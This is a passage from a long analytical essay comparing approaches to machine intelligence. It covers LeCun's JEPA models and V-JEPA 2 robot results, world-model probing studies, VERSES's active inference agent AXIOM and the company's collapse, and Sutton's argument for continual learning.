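An LLM or a pixel generator has a fixed target. If the next token is "bread", that is the target even if nobody could have guessed it. In a JEPA, the encoder helps determine its own target, so it can keep the path of a thrown ball and drop the position of each blade of grass. But it could also produce the same vector for every video, which would make prediction perfect but useless. Researchers call this failure collapse. To guard against it, V-JEPA 2 uses a second encoder to produce the targets. The second encoder's weights are a slow-moving average of the first encoder's weights, rather than being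 trained directly.

This has a drawback that LeCun's supporters rarely mention. Researchers can compare two LLMs by their loss on the same text, as Pachocki does. But each JEPA has its own targets, and a very low loss may be a sign of collapse, so researchers have to compare JEPAs by testing what they can do.

LeCun does not object to scaling itself. Assran and colleagues raised average accuracy on six image and video classification tasks by 4 percentage points, to 88.2%, by using 11 times as many videos, a larger encoder, longer training and higher resolution.

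### V-JEPA 2 on a robot arm

A model that fills in hidden blocks can't predict what a robot's movements will do. The Meta team therefore froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm that people controlled remotely. Given the current frame, the arm's position and a movement, the predictor outputs the vectors for the next frame. The data included failures as well as successes, and the team supplied no rewards or task labels.

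A person gives the robot a photograph of the goal. The system samples 800 possible movements, predicts the result of each and keeps those whose predicted vectors are nearest to the goal's. It then samples new movements around the best ones, for ten rounds in all. The arm makes the chosen movement, the camera takes a new picture and the search starts again. Each movement takes about 16 seconds to plan.

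The team tested this on robot arms in two laboratories absent from the training data, with ten trials per task in each. One baseline was Octo, a 2024 model that imitates human demonstrations. It had trained on more than a million robot recordings before the team trained it further on the same robot dataset. The other was Cosmos, a video generator that the team adapted to predict the effects of robot movements and tested only in the second laboratory.

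| Task | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2, both labs | V-JEPA 2, second lab | Cosmos, second lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% | 60% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% | 80% | 0% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% | 50% | 0% |

The result for Cosmos is the most relevant to LeCun's claim about generation, since both systems planned the same way. Cosmos needed four minutes per movement even with a tenth as many samples, so a full pick-and-place attempt would have taken over an hour. The smaller search may explain part of its weakness, but slow planning is still a drawback of generating every detail, at least until generators become much faster.

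Absolute performance was modest. For pick-and-place, people gave the system photographs of two intermediate stages, the object in the gripper and the object near its destination, so it never had to work out the sequence. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked. The system succeeded more often at pick-and-place than at grasping alone, even though pick-and-place requires a grasp. With only ten trials per condition, this could be due to luck, and the intermediate photographs may also have helped. Octo is also a weak baseline by 2026 standards.

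V-JEPA 2 has a clearer lead in forecasting human actions. When it predicted what a cook would do one second later, its top five guesses included the correct action 39.7% of the time (averaged over types of action). The best earlier system, which used an LLM with eight times as many parameters, scored 27.6%. But the team also connected the V-JEPA 2 encoder to an LLM, and the combined model got the best scores of any model of that size on several tests of answering questions about videos, so a JEPA may turn out to be a good component of the systems that LeCun wants to replace.

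### AMI and the work since

AMI raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* pointed out that it then had neither a product nor a research result in its own name. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said that AMI was not the kind of startup that can release a product in three months, because it "starts with fundamental research", according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. The closest thing to a track record was VL-JEPA, a vision-language model that LeCun and several future AMI engineers had published in December 2025. With 1.6 billion parameters, it reportedly matched the best 2-billion-parameter models while using 2.85 times fewer decoding operations, which is a useful saving but not a new kind of ability.

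In May, LeCun, David Klindt and Randall Balestriero proved a more fundamental result. They established the conditions under which LeJEPA, a newer version of the architecture, recovers the true variables behind its observations, such as an object's position and speed. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026), the hidden variables must follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, and the data must cover the possible states roughly evenly. On a simulated two-jointed arm that moved through its range evenly, the model's representation accounted for about 95% of the variation in the true joint angles. When the data came from an arm pursuing a goal, the figure never exceeded 50%.

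Goal-seeking robots, children and people with video cameras all produce data of the second kind. The theorem proves for the first time that this architecture can in principle find the real structure of a scene by predicting in a learned space, but it doesn't guarantee that a model that learns from YouTube will do so.

*LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) reports faster progress in control. The LeWAM model learns to represent states, predict the next state and choose actions together, whereas earlier JEPAs learned these in stages. In visual planning, its success rate was 89.7% on tasks that involve a lot of contact with objects, compared with 28.6% for other JEPAs, and 46.2% on long tasks, compared with 10.9%. Planning was also 32 times faster. On imitating demonstrations, LeWAM was only competitive with established methods.

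### Do predictors form world models anyway?

LeCun's redesign is unnecessary if an LLM's training already produces an internal model of whatever generated the text. Researchers can test whether training does this in small artificial worlds where they know the right answer.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small GPT-style network on transcripts of the board game Othello, each a list of squares such as "A4". The network received no rules and no picture of the board, but it learned to predict legal moves, though the number of possible games is far too large to memorize. The researchers then trained small classifiers, called probes, which successfully read the state of each square from the network's internal activity. When the researchers altered that activity to flip a disc, the network's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board, so the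 network was using this information to make its predictions.

Neel Nanda and colleagues showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that a much simpler probe could read the board if it classified discs by whether they belonged to the player about to move, instead of by whether they were black or white. Yuan and Søgaard repeated the test with seven language models in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy.

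These experiments refute the claim that next-token prediction can never produce a model of the underlying situation. They are weaker evidence that LLMs can learn physics from text. The network trained only on Othello, where the list of moves completely determines the board, whereas ordinary text about kitchens determines very little about where the cups are.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, set a stricter test than whether a representation can be read from a network. A physicist who knows Newton's laws can use them on new problems, so a network with a Newtonian world model should need very little data to learn new tasks that depend on those laws. They trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary orbits, 20 billion tokens in all. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets'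 positions.

Then they trained it briefly to output the gravitational force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. The network's predicted forces were inaccurate. Software that searches for a formula to fit them found a different absurd law for each of five samples of solar systems, including $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the real law every time.

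The test was harsh in one respect, because the force depends on the planet's mass and positions reveal almost nothing about that mass. A planet much lighter than its sun follows the same path whatever its mass. But this is only a limited excuse, since three of the five formulas leave out distance altogether.

The same group returned to Othello and tested whether a transformer learning a new task treats two sequences of moves alike when they lead to the same board. Pretraining on games did not make this more likely. The pretrained network scored 0.703, against 0.708 for an untrained one. When the group trained a pretrained network to reproduce the board, it often produced a wrong board that still had the right set of legal next moves, so it had kept what it needed to predict the next token. This is compatible with the earlier Othello results, because a probe can find information that a network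 doesn't rely on when it learns something else.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, February 2026) traced much of the orbital failure to how the data were encoded. Vafa's group had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each a separate token, so the network had to learn that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. Even after 20 billion tokens, its map of space was distorted. Liu and colleagues instead gave a transformer continuous coordinates and added noise to its training inputs so that small errors would not compound. It learned to fit ellipses to orbits, as Kepler had. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it learned to represent forces, as Newton had.

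These results give some support to both camps. A transformer trained to predict the next state can learn Newtonian forces without JEPA. But LeCun's complaint about chopping continuous data into tokens looks well founded, and the fix relied on researchers already knowing that the next position depends only on the last two. More data brought diminishing returns. Vafa's result also casts doubt on Pachocki's use of loss as a measure of intelligence, since the orbital network predicted almost perfectly without learning a usable theory of gravity. However, that network was small and trained on one kind of data, while an LLM is trained on physics textbooks and can write down Newton's law.

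### Robots and cars as evidence

LeCun often points out that no robot can do what a cat can do. He also notes that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while companies use enormous amounts of recorded driving to train their cars. These observations are fair evidence that machines learn physical skills inefficiently, but much weaker evidence against LLMs, because no JEPA robot can do what a cat can do either. Clumsy hands, poor touch sensors and a shortage of recorded actions also limit robots.

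Self-driving cars show that a system can perform well even if it learns inefficiently. Waymo's driverless cars carry paying passengers in several American cities, using laser sensors, detailed maps and a great deal of driving data. They would still do badly by Chollet's definition of intelligence, which takes into account how much practice a skill took.

Foundation models have become a common starting point for robots. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that its model π0.5, which began as a network trained on images and text from the web, could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. It still made mistakes, but it coped with unfamiliar homes partly because of what it had learned from the web. That is hard to reconcile with the view that such training cannot lead to physical understanding. V-JEPA 2 worked in unfamiliar laboratories after training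 on far less robot data, but its tasks were simpler and a person supplied pictures of each stage. Nobody has yet compared the two kinds of system using the same robot and data in the same kitchen.

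## The case for active inference

LeCun would change what a neural network learns to predict. Active inference, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory that VERSES offered to OpenAI, is a more radical change. An agent assigns explicit probabilities to the possible states of the world, updates them after each observation, and uses a closely related calculation to choose its actions. AXIOM, the system that VERSES described in most detail, has no neural network.

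### Free energy

Someone looks out in the morning and sees a wet pavement. Rain falls on 20% of nights. The pavement is wet after 90% of rainy nights, and after 10% of dry ones because of street cleaning. How strongly should the person believe that it rained?

Active inference answers by minimising a quantity called variational free energy:

$$F = D_{KL}[q(s)\,\|\,p(s)] - \mathbb{E}_q[\ln p(o \mid s)]$$

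- $s$ is the hidden state of the world (rain or no rain) and $o$ the observation (wet pavement).
- $p(s)$ is the prior, the probability of each state before the observation, and $q(s)$ is the belief that the agent adopts after it.
- $D_{KL}[q(s)\,\|\,p(s)]$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the belief has moved from the prior. It is zero if the belief has not moved.
- $\mathbb{E}_q[\ln p(o \mid s)]$ is how well the belief explains the observation, averaged over the states in proportion to how strongly the agent believes in them.

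| Belief that it rained | Movement from the prior | Failure to explain the wet pavement | $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 1.86 | 1.86 |
| 69% | 0.57 | 0.78 | 1.35 |
| 95% | 1.34 | 0.22 | 1.56 |

Keeping the prior belief leaves the wet pavement unexplained, while near-certainty moves too far from the prior. $F$ is lowest at 69%, exactly the answer Bayes' rule gives. Its value there is $-\ln p(o)$, the surprise of seeing a wet pavement at all.

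An LLM's training penalty has the same form, so the two approaches have more in common than VERSES's letter suggests. But an active inference agent computes an explicit belief about what caused the observation, while researchers need probes to find any such belief in an LLM.

### Choosing between reward and information

To act, the agent compares possible plans by their expected free energy. For a plan $\pi$, one can write it as

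$$G(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}[\ln \tilde{p}(o)] - \mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}[q(s \mid o,\pi)\,\|\,q(s \mid \pi)]\big]$$

and the agent picks the plan with the lowest $G$. The first term stands for reward. Here $\tilde{p}(o)$ encodes the agent's preferences as probabilities, so it treats what it wants as what it expects to see. The second term is the information that the agent expects to gain, measured by how far the new observations should move its beliefs.

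Suppose box A always pays 6 coins. Box B pays either 10 coins every time or nothing every time, with even odds, and opening it once reveals which. Let each coin add 0.1 to the logarithm of the preference. Opening A gives $G = -0.6$, because the agent learns nothing. Opening B pays only 5 coins on average, but it also provides an information gain of $\ln 2 = 0.69$, so $G = -0.5 - 0.69 = -1.19$. The agent opens B because its $G$ is lower. If B pays, the agent stays with it, and otherwise it switches to A. Over ten turns it averages 77 coins, compared with 60 for always opening A.

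The result depends on the exchange rate between coins and information, which the designer sets. If each coin counts for 1 instead of 0.1, A scores −6 and B −5.69, and the agent never looks. The agent also values information that it can no longer use, so with only one turn left it would still open B, losing one coin on average. An ordinary planner that calculated all ten turns in advance would also find the 77-coin strategy and wouldn't make this mistake, but such planning quickly becomes impractical in larger problems because it takes too much computation, and the information term is a substitute that takes little.

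### Why its holders expect adaptable, safe and sustainable systems

In *The Science and Standards Behind the Breakthrough*, VERSES criticizes today's networks for being "frozen" after training, with no explicit way to update beliefs while in use. An active inference agent updates both its beliefs about the current situation and its general knowledge at every observation. The criticism is fair about general knowledge, since an LLM's weights stay fixed, but less so about the current situation. The small network in Kenneth Li's Othello experiments tracked the board move by move even though its weights were fixed.

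VERSES's argument for safety has two parts. It wants to build large systems from small models that people already understand, so that an engineer can trace each one's contribution to a decision. It also wants agents to seek a stable condition, as a thermostat does, rather than maximise a reward without limit. An agent that aims to keep a room at 20°C has no reason to heat it to 40°C. VERSES adds that the agent's idea of stability can evolve, which might prevent it from exploiting flaws in a fixed goal. But a goal that evolves can also drift away from what the agent's owner wanted, and an agent with a modest target might still take drastic steps to make sure it keeps meeting that target. Engineers who understand each small model also may not understand a system in which millions of them interact.

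VERSES expects active inference to be sustainable for reasons of data and hardware. It points out that LLMs train on orders of magnitude more language than an infant hears. A learner that starts with sensible assumptions and keeps track of its uncertainty can look for the observations that would teach it most. VERSES's *Letter from the CEO* claimed "promising evidence" of matching deep learning with orders of magnitude less data and compute. In December 2023, the company called its results preliminary and promised to publish them, with tests on industry benchmarks, over the following year.

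### AXIOM and its ten games

The detailed evidence came in May 2025, when Heins and colleagues (2025), in *AXIOM*, presented an agent that learns simple video games from pixels. It has four main components, each a mixture model, meaning a model that sorts data into clusters:

1. One groups the pixels of each frame into objects with a position, a colour and a size.
2. Another sorts objects into types by colour and shape, so that what the agent learns about one applies to others like it.
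3. A third keeps a library of simple motions, such as falling or sliding.
4. The last predicts an object's next motion and the reward from its position and type, the nearest other object, and the agent's action.

AXIOM processes each frame once and discards it. If an existing cluster fits the new data well enough, AXIOM adjusts that cluster; otherwise, it adds a new one. Every 500 frames, it looks for clusters to merge. For example, after a ball has hit the bottom of the screen in several places and the player has lost points each time, AXIOM can merge those events into a rule that covers the whole bottom edge. To choose an action, it simulates between 64 and 512 possible futures and scores them by expected free energy.

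The team built ten games with the help of an LLM and gave every agent 10,000 steps in each. The baselines were two deep reinforcement learning systems that learn from relatively little data. BBF learns the value of actions directly, while DreamerV3 learns a neural world model and plans with it. The table gives average total reward over ten runs.

| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without the information term |
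|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −71 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −7 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −32 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 190 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 200 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 207 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 216 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 181 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −43 |

Heins and colleagues write that AXIOM matched or beat both baselines in every game, but by their own averages it came last in Cross and Drive. It beat both baselines in six games and tied with the better one in two. Its lead was very large in Gold and Hunt, and clear in Explode and Fruits. In Bounce and Impact, the runs varied enough that its lead over DreamerV3 could be luck.

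The last column is awkward for the theory because AXIOM averaged more reward without the information term in eight of the ten games, though often by less than the variation between runs. The researchers explain that the term encouraged the agent to visit places that were informative but lost it points. In the box example, the agent had nine turns left to use what it learned. A budget of 10,000 steps may be too short for exploration to raise the score in most of these games, but in that case the games give little support to the part of active inference that is supposed to make an agent curious. Removing cluster merging had a much larger effect, lowering the score from 190 to 45 in Gold and from 206 to 48 in Hunt.

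The figures for size and speed, measured on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, are more mixed than the company's slogans:

| | Parameters | Learning, per step | Planning, per step | Total for 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AXIOM | 0.3 to 1.6 million | 18 ms | 252 to 534 ms | 45 to 92 minutes |
| BBF | 6.5 million | 135 ms | none | 23 minutes |
| DreamerV3 | 420 million | 221 ms | 823 ms | 174 minutes |

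AXIOM is small and learns a lot from each frame, but its planning makes it slower overall than BBF. The result supports the claim about data better than the claim about compute.

AXIOM's designers also built in the assumptions that the world consists of objects, that each has a single position, colour and size, that motion is made up of straight-line pieces, and that an object is affected mainly by whatever is nearest. The games consist of single-coloured shapes that behave in just this way. BBF and DreamerV3 had to learn about objects from scratch, from shrunken images, and the researchers confirmed that with more steps these baselines eventually improved in the games where they had seemed to learn nothing. The experiment therefore shows that good assumptions greatly reduce the data needed, but not how much of the reduction came from active inference. A comparison with a deep network given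 the same list of objects and positions would help to separate the two effects.

The explicit variables made AXIOM easier to inspect and correct. The researchers could plot where on the screen it expected to lose points. When they changed every object's colour halfway through a game, its score dropped, then recovered as it learned the new types. They could also warn it that colours might change, so that it identified objects by shape and avoided the drop. Nobody can edit an LLM's assumptions so directly, though users can tell an LLM about a change of colours in plain English.

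### The Mastermind test

VERSES had earlier compared its commercial product, Genius, with OpenAI's o1-preview at Mastermind, in which a player guesses a hidden code of coloured pegs and learns after each guess how many were right. Best of AI's *VERSES Genius™ Outperforms OpenAI Model in Code-Breaking Challenge, "Mastermind* (2024) reports that Genius solved every game and o1-preview solved 71%. According to VERSES, Genius took just over 5 minutes of computing for 100 games and cost about $0.05, while OpenAI's model took 12.5 hours and cost $263.

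The vendor tested its own product on a game well suited to it. The standard version of Mastermind has 1,296 possible codes, and a short program can list them all and cross out those that contradict the feedback. Donald Knuth published a method in 1977 that never needs more than five guesses. The test shows that in 2024 a reasoning model working in text was an expensive and unreliable way to do exact elimination. It doesn't show that Genius reasons better in general, and an LLM that can run code could write the elimination program itself.

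VERSES's follow-up, *Genius Outperforms DeepSeek R1 in Code-Breaking Challenge, Mastermind*, reported a 45% success rate for R1, a Chinese reasoning model. It also reported an average of 5 minutes 34 seconds per game and a total of 26 hours for 100 games, but that average implies a total of only about 9 hours.

### What became of the programme

VERSES later announced results on Atari games and in simulated robotics. In February 2026 it was applying AXIOM to ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions, according to Quartr's *VERSES (VERS) Status update summary* (2026). The company appears never to have published a score. VERSES released the code for both the agent and the games, but it is unclear whether anyone outside the company has reproduced the AXIOM results.

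VERSES ran out of money first. It had revenue of $100,700 and a net loss of $9.87 million in the quarter to 30 September 2025, according to Quartr's *VERSES (VERS) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2025). In February 2026, VERSES announced that its founders, Gabriel René and Dan Mapes, had resigned and that it would focus on financial services. On 18 June, VERSES (2026) said that it would stop all AI research and development after failing for four months to raise money, merge or sell assets. Friston resigned, as did the president and the chief technology officer, who left after disagreements with the board over unpaid wages and other matters. In July, VERSES (2026) reported that the interim chief executive and the chief financial officer had also left.

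The collapse of VERSES matters mainly because the company had the strongest commercial reason to take active inference beyond toy problems, and it left that work undone. Neither the collapse nor AMI's billion dollars proves whether active inference or JEPA is right.

Other researchers continue on a small scale. *JAXbounce* (2026) offers a game similar to Pong as a benchmark for active inference "beyond low dimensional environments", which suggests that the field is still at an early stage. *F3-AGI v4.0* (2026) describes an active inference agent that completed all 15 levels of five games modelled on ARC-AGI-3. It scored 89% on a measure of how few actions it used. A version without a mechanism for pruning useless actions also finished every level but scored only 46%, so much of the efficiency came from pruning. The games were the project's own local ones, not the official benchmark.

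### Objections and replies

No active inference system has shown anything like the breadth of an LLM, which can write a contract, debug a program and explain a joke. Supporters can reply that deep learning was also an underdog for decades, as VERSES points out, and that their approach has received far less money. That explains the gap but gives no reason to expect it to close. Early language models improved steadily as they grew, and AXIOM has no comparable record.

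Sutton's bitter lesson is an argument against built-in assumptions like these. Heins and colleagues found that fixing by hand the distance at which objects interact raised AXIOM's average reward in nine of the ten games, but someone had to tune that distance for each game. They acknowledge that engineers supplied the assumptions, and hope that future systems will learn them from data. One defence of the assumptions is that human infants also seem to expect objects to persist and move smoothly. But those expectations evolved over a very long time, and nobody knows how to write down the equivalent for law or medicine.

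Exact inference also quickly becomes impossible as the number of facts grows. A world with 300 yes-or-no facts has about $2 \times 10^{90}$ possible states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. AXIOM treats many of its beliefs as independent of each other, which greatly reduces the computation but loses information. Suppose a coin is under one of two cups. An agent with independent beliefs about each cup can give each a 50% chance of hiding the coin, but it then also gives a 25% chance that there is a coin under both. The letter's breakthrough was supposed to solve this "tractability problem". AXIOM shows that fast approximations work for a few coloured shapes, but not whether they work when thousands of facts depend on one another.

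Critics of the underlying theory, Friston's free energy principle, say it is loose enough to fit any behaviour. A robot that keeps driving into a wall minimises expected free energy if its preferences favour hitting walls, and one can always choose the preferences after seeing the behaviour. VERSES likens the principle to the principle of least action in physics, which also predicts nothing until a physicist specifies the forces. This is a reasonable defence of the mathematics, but it means that each system built on the principle has to be judged on its own results. AXIOM's success is therefore evidence for its particular assumptions about objects much more than for a general law of intelligence.

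Combining active inference with LLMs, as VERSES's letter proposed, would avoid several of these problems, because an LLM can supply broad knowledge while an explicit model tracks the situation. *Tycho* (2026) does something similar without active inference. One LLM agent plays an unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 game, while another writes a program that predicts how the game will respond and revises the program when a prediction fails. The resulting world model is readable and changes with experience during play, which are two of the properties VERSES wanted. Because an LLM writes the model, nobody has to specify in advance what kinds of object the game will contain.

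## The case that intelligence must learn from its own experience

Tycho rewrites its model of a game while it plays, but the weights of the LLM that does the rewriting don't change. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, considers this a basic fault. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he described LLMs as mimics of people that never figure out for themselves what to do. His complaint has two parts, which have not held up equally well. The first is that an imitator has no goal and gets no feedback from the world, and the second is that it stops learning when training ends.

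### An imitator without a goal

Sutton thinks an agent knows something about the world only if it can test that knowledge against what happens. The agent predicts the result of an action, acts, and sees whether the prediction was right. In pretraining, an LLM learns to predict what people say, which Sutton distinguishes from predicting what will happen. Patel suggested that imitation might still give a model a good starting point for learning from experience. Sutton disagreed because he sees such a starting point as an initial guess about the truth, and he thinks pretraining provides no truth to guess about.

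He also adopts John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. He doesn't count predicting the next token as a goal, because the prediction doesn't influence what comes next.

The claim about truth goes too far. A lab report that describes a method and then gives the result lets a reader test a prediction about the world without running the experiment. The claim about goals describes pretraining well, but not all of training. When the K2 Team rewarded copies of its model for completing tasks in a sandbox, those copies had a goal, and their actions could be right or wrong. Patel made the same point with olympiad mathematics. Sutton answered that mathematics involves working out consequences by computation, whereas an agent has to learn about the empirical world. That answer is less convincing for an agent that runs unfamiliar software and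 has to discover what the software does.

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) instead proposes agents that learn mostly from data they generate by acting. (David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the first program to beat a champion at Go.) Each agent would have one stream of experience lasting years, rather than separate conversations, and would use software, instruments and sensors as well as dialogue. Its rewards would come from measured consequences, such as how a cake tastes to someone who eats it, rather than an expert's rating of the recipe. The agent would also plan with a model of what its actions do, and it might think in something other than human language.

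Silver and Sutton's main argument is that relying on imitation and human ratings limits how capable an AI system can become. Raters can't reward a strategy they don't recognize as good. An agent trained on the human reasoning of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and would have needed to interact with the world to find a better theory. Their best example is AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

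A proof checker is never wrong, but few activities other than proving theorems have a comparable way to check results. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier RL agents mastered games but did not extend to open-ended problems. They suggest, without giving an experiment that tests it, that a neural network could combine real-world signals into a reward. For a user who wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps, then adjust the combination when the user complains.

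Their essay is also more favorable to LLMs than Sutton was in his interview with Patel five months later. It describes present technology, with the right algorithms, as a sufficient foundation, and its definition of learning includes adaptation in context. In the interview, Sutton said that starting from LLMs was starting in the wrong place, because researchers who begin with human knowledge have always become locked into it. AlphaProof is a difficulty for this harsher position, since it began with human proofs and went beyond them.

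### A worker who never improves

Sutton's main surviving objection is that language models don't keep learning after training. One reason this matters, he argues, is what he calls the big world hypothesis, that the world is too large for anyone to teach an agent everything in advance. A new employee, for example, has to find out what a particular client likes and how the company works, which no training corpus contains.

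Patel (2025) reached a similar view after spending more than 100 hours trying to get LLMs to tidy transcripts, choose clips and co-write essays for his podcast. He rated the results five out of ten. His human editors also started out imperfect, but they noticed small things and improved. He compared instructing an LLM to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after the first mistake and giving written notes to the next. A model did pick up his preferences during a long session, after he had rewritten several of its paragraphs, but it lost them when the session ended. He estimated that if AI progress stopped at that point, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

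Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied to the essay, guessed that ordinary fine-tuning with a little RL would solve Patel's podcasting problems, and that no developer had yet packaged it as an easy feature. He also thought that failure to learn was not models' main limitation, and that on software projects of a few hours they were more often confused. Flagship models have since taken on much longer tasks without any lasting learning from them. This supports Greenblatt on that point, but it is weak evidence about jobs where most of the value comes from knowing one employer well.

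Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks the problem is more general. In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He imagines two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks LLMs resemble the first. He adds that a person isn't an AGI in the usual sense either, since each of us lacks a huge amount of knowledge and learns what a job requires. He would rather build something like a brilliant 15-year-old who can learn any profession.

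In *A trillion dollars is a terrible thing to waste*, Marcus presents the remark as confirmation of what he has argued since 2018. Sutskever agrees with him that scaling alone will not be enough, but still has great faith in deep learning. He believes that some undiscovered (or at least unpublished) principle of machine learning explains the human advantage. He called that advantage "super obvious" but cited no measurement of it. He has raised $3 billion to pursue his ideas about the principle, which he declined to describe.

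### Why developers freeze the weights

Developers have practical reasons not to change a model's weights once people are using it. One set of weights can serve millions of users at once, whereas weights trained on each user's interactions would have to be stored separately. Training on a token also takes about three times as much arithmetic as just processing it. And if a model kept changing, its developer would have to keep testing it for safety, since malicious users might cause some of the changes.

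A deeper obstacle is that new learning can destroy old learning. For example, a tiny network might predict a shopping bill by adding the prices of the items in the basket. Its two weights are its estimates of the price of an apple and the price of a pear. In task A, it learns that an apple and a pear together cost 4. In task B, it learns that an apple alone costs 3.

| Stage | Apple | Pear | Prediction for both (correct: 4) | Prediction for an apple (correct: 3) |
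|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After task A | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| After task B | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| After alternating between A and B | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

Training on A divides the error equally between the two weights. Training on B then raises the apple's price to 3 and leaves the pear's unchanged, because there is no pear in the basket. The network now gets A wrong, although prices of 3 and 1 would have satisfied both tasks. Training on A again lowers both prices by 0.5, and training on B again restores the apple's to 3. Each such round halves the remaining error on A.

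The same thing happens in networks with billions of weights, because each weight contributes to many skills and training on a new task adjusts the weights for that task alone. Researchers call a severe loss of old skills catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) traces the discovery to 1989 work on training networks on one task after another. In it, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network sums involving 1 and then sums involving 2, and it quickly forgot the first set.

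Alternating between the tasks is a remedy called replay. It works well if the trainer still has the old data, but it requires going over old material again and again. Other remedies penalize changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, or freeze the whole network and train a small set of extra weights beside it. Protecting old weights leaves less room for new skills.

### Learning without touching the weights

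In-context learning avoids forgetting altogether. In 2024 Google's Gemini team gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a 500-page grammar of Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers, with a word list and about 400 translated sentences. The model then translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that nearly all of the benefit came from the book's translated examples rather than its explanations of grammar (*Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, 2024).

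The best controlled evidence on work tasks comes from *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, a series of related tasks in each of four settings: repairing one code library, handling files through an app, taking measurements in a simulated laboratory, and correcting queries to one database. The agent did the tasks, 109 in all, in five different orders. It made 16 attempts at each new task, and the researchers scored these before it could learn from them, so any improvement had to come from earlier tasks.

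Without memory of earlier tasks, the agent succeeded in 28.8% of attempts. When the researchers added records of its past attempts to its prompt, the success rate rose to 49.4%. Adding reinforcement learning, which updated a small set of extra weights after each round, raised it to 51.6%. About nine tenths of the improvement therefore came from adding the records to the prompt.

That is a problem for Sutton's view that experience should go into the weights. The agent looked up fewer things it had already seen, as one would hope of somebody getting to know a workplace. But it also often skipped inspecting the new task and checking its answer, and the reinforcement learning only partly restored these steps. The two kinds of learning seem to have different effects. Mirtaheri and colleagues also cite a test of instruction-following in which updating the weights beat in-context learning, so the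 result may not apply to every kind of task.

The series were short, with 44 tasks at most. A prompt has a limited size, and a longer one takes more computation to process. If a worker takes in 20,000 words a day, or roughly 27,000 tokens, even a context of 512,000 tokens, like that of the largest K2 model, is full after 19 working days, and some of the text must then be removed to make room for more.

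An external memory keeps notes outside the prompt and retrieves the relevant ones. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes an agent that turns each episode into rules in plain language. With both Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5, the agent's success rate rose as the rules accumulated, but stayed flat without the memory. Each model also did better with the other's notes than with none. Unlike weights, the notes can transfer to another model, so a company could switch suppliers and keep what its old model had learned.

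Some skills are hard to put into notes, as Patel's saxophone example shows. He also found that when a session summary left out the reason for an improvement he had worked out with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the agent would undo it. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested frontier models with several kinds of memory and found that keeping past experience in the prompt beat dedicated memory systems. Agents often concluded too much from the latest observation or failed to use something they had already learned. Current models apparently haven't mastered deciding what to write down and when to look it up.

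### Learning by changing the weights

Test-time training updates a model's weights for the task at hand. In work published in 2025, Ekin Akyürek and colleagues gave a model with 8 billion parameters ten solved examples of a task. Their software made practice problems by hiding one solution at a time, trained a few extra weights on these, and then gave the model the real question. Accuracy on a set of difficult reasoning tasks was 57.8%, compared with 50.5% when the examples were only in the prompt. The software discarded the extra weights after each task, so the model kept its earlier knowledge but retained nothing from the training.

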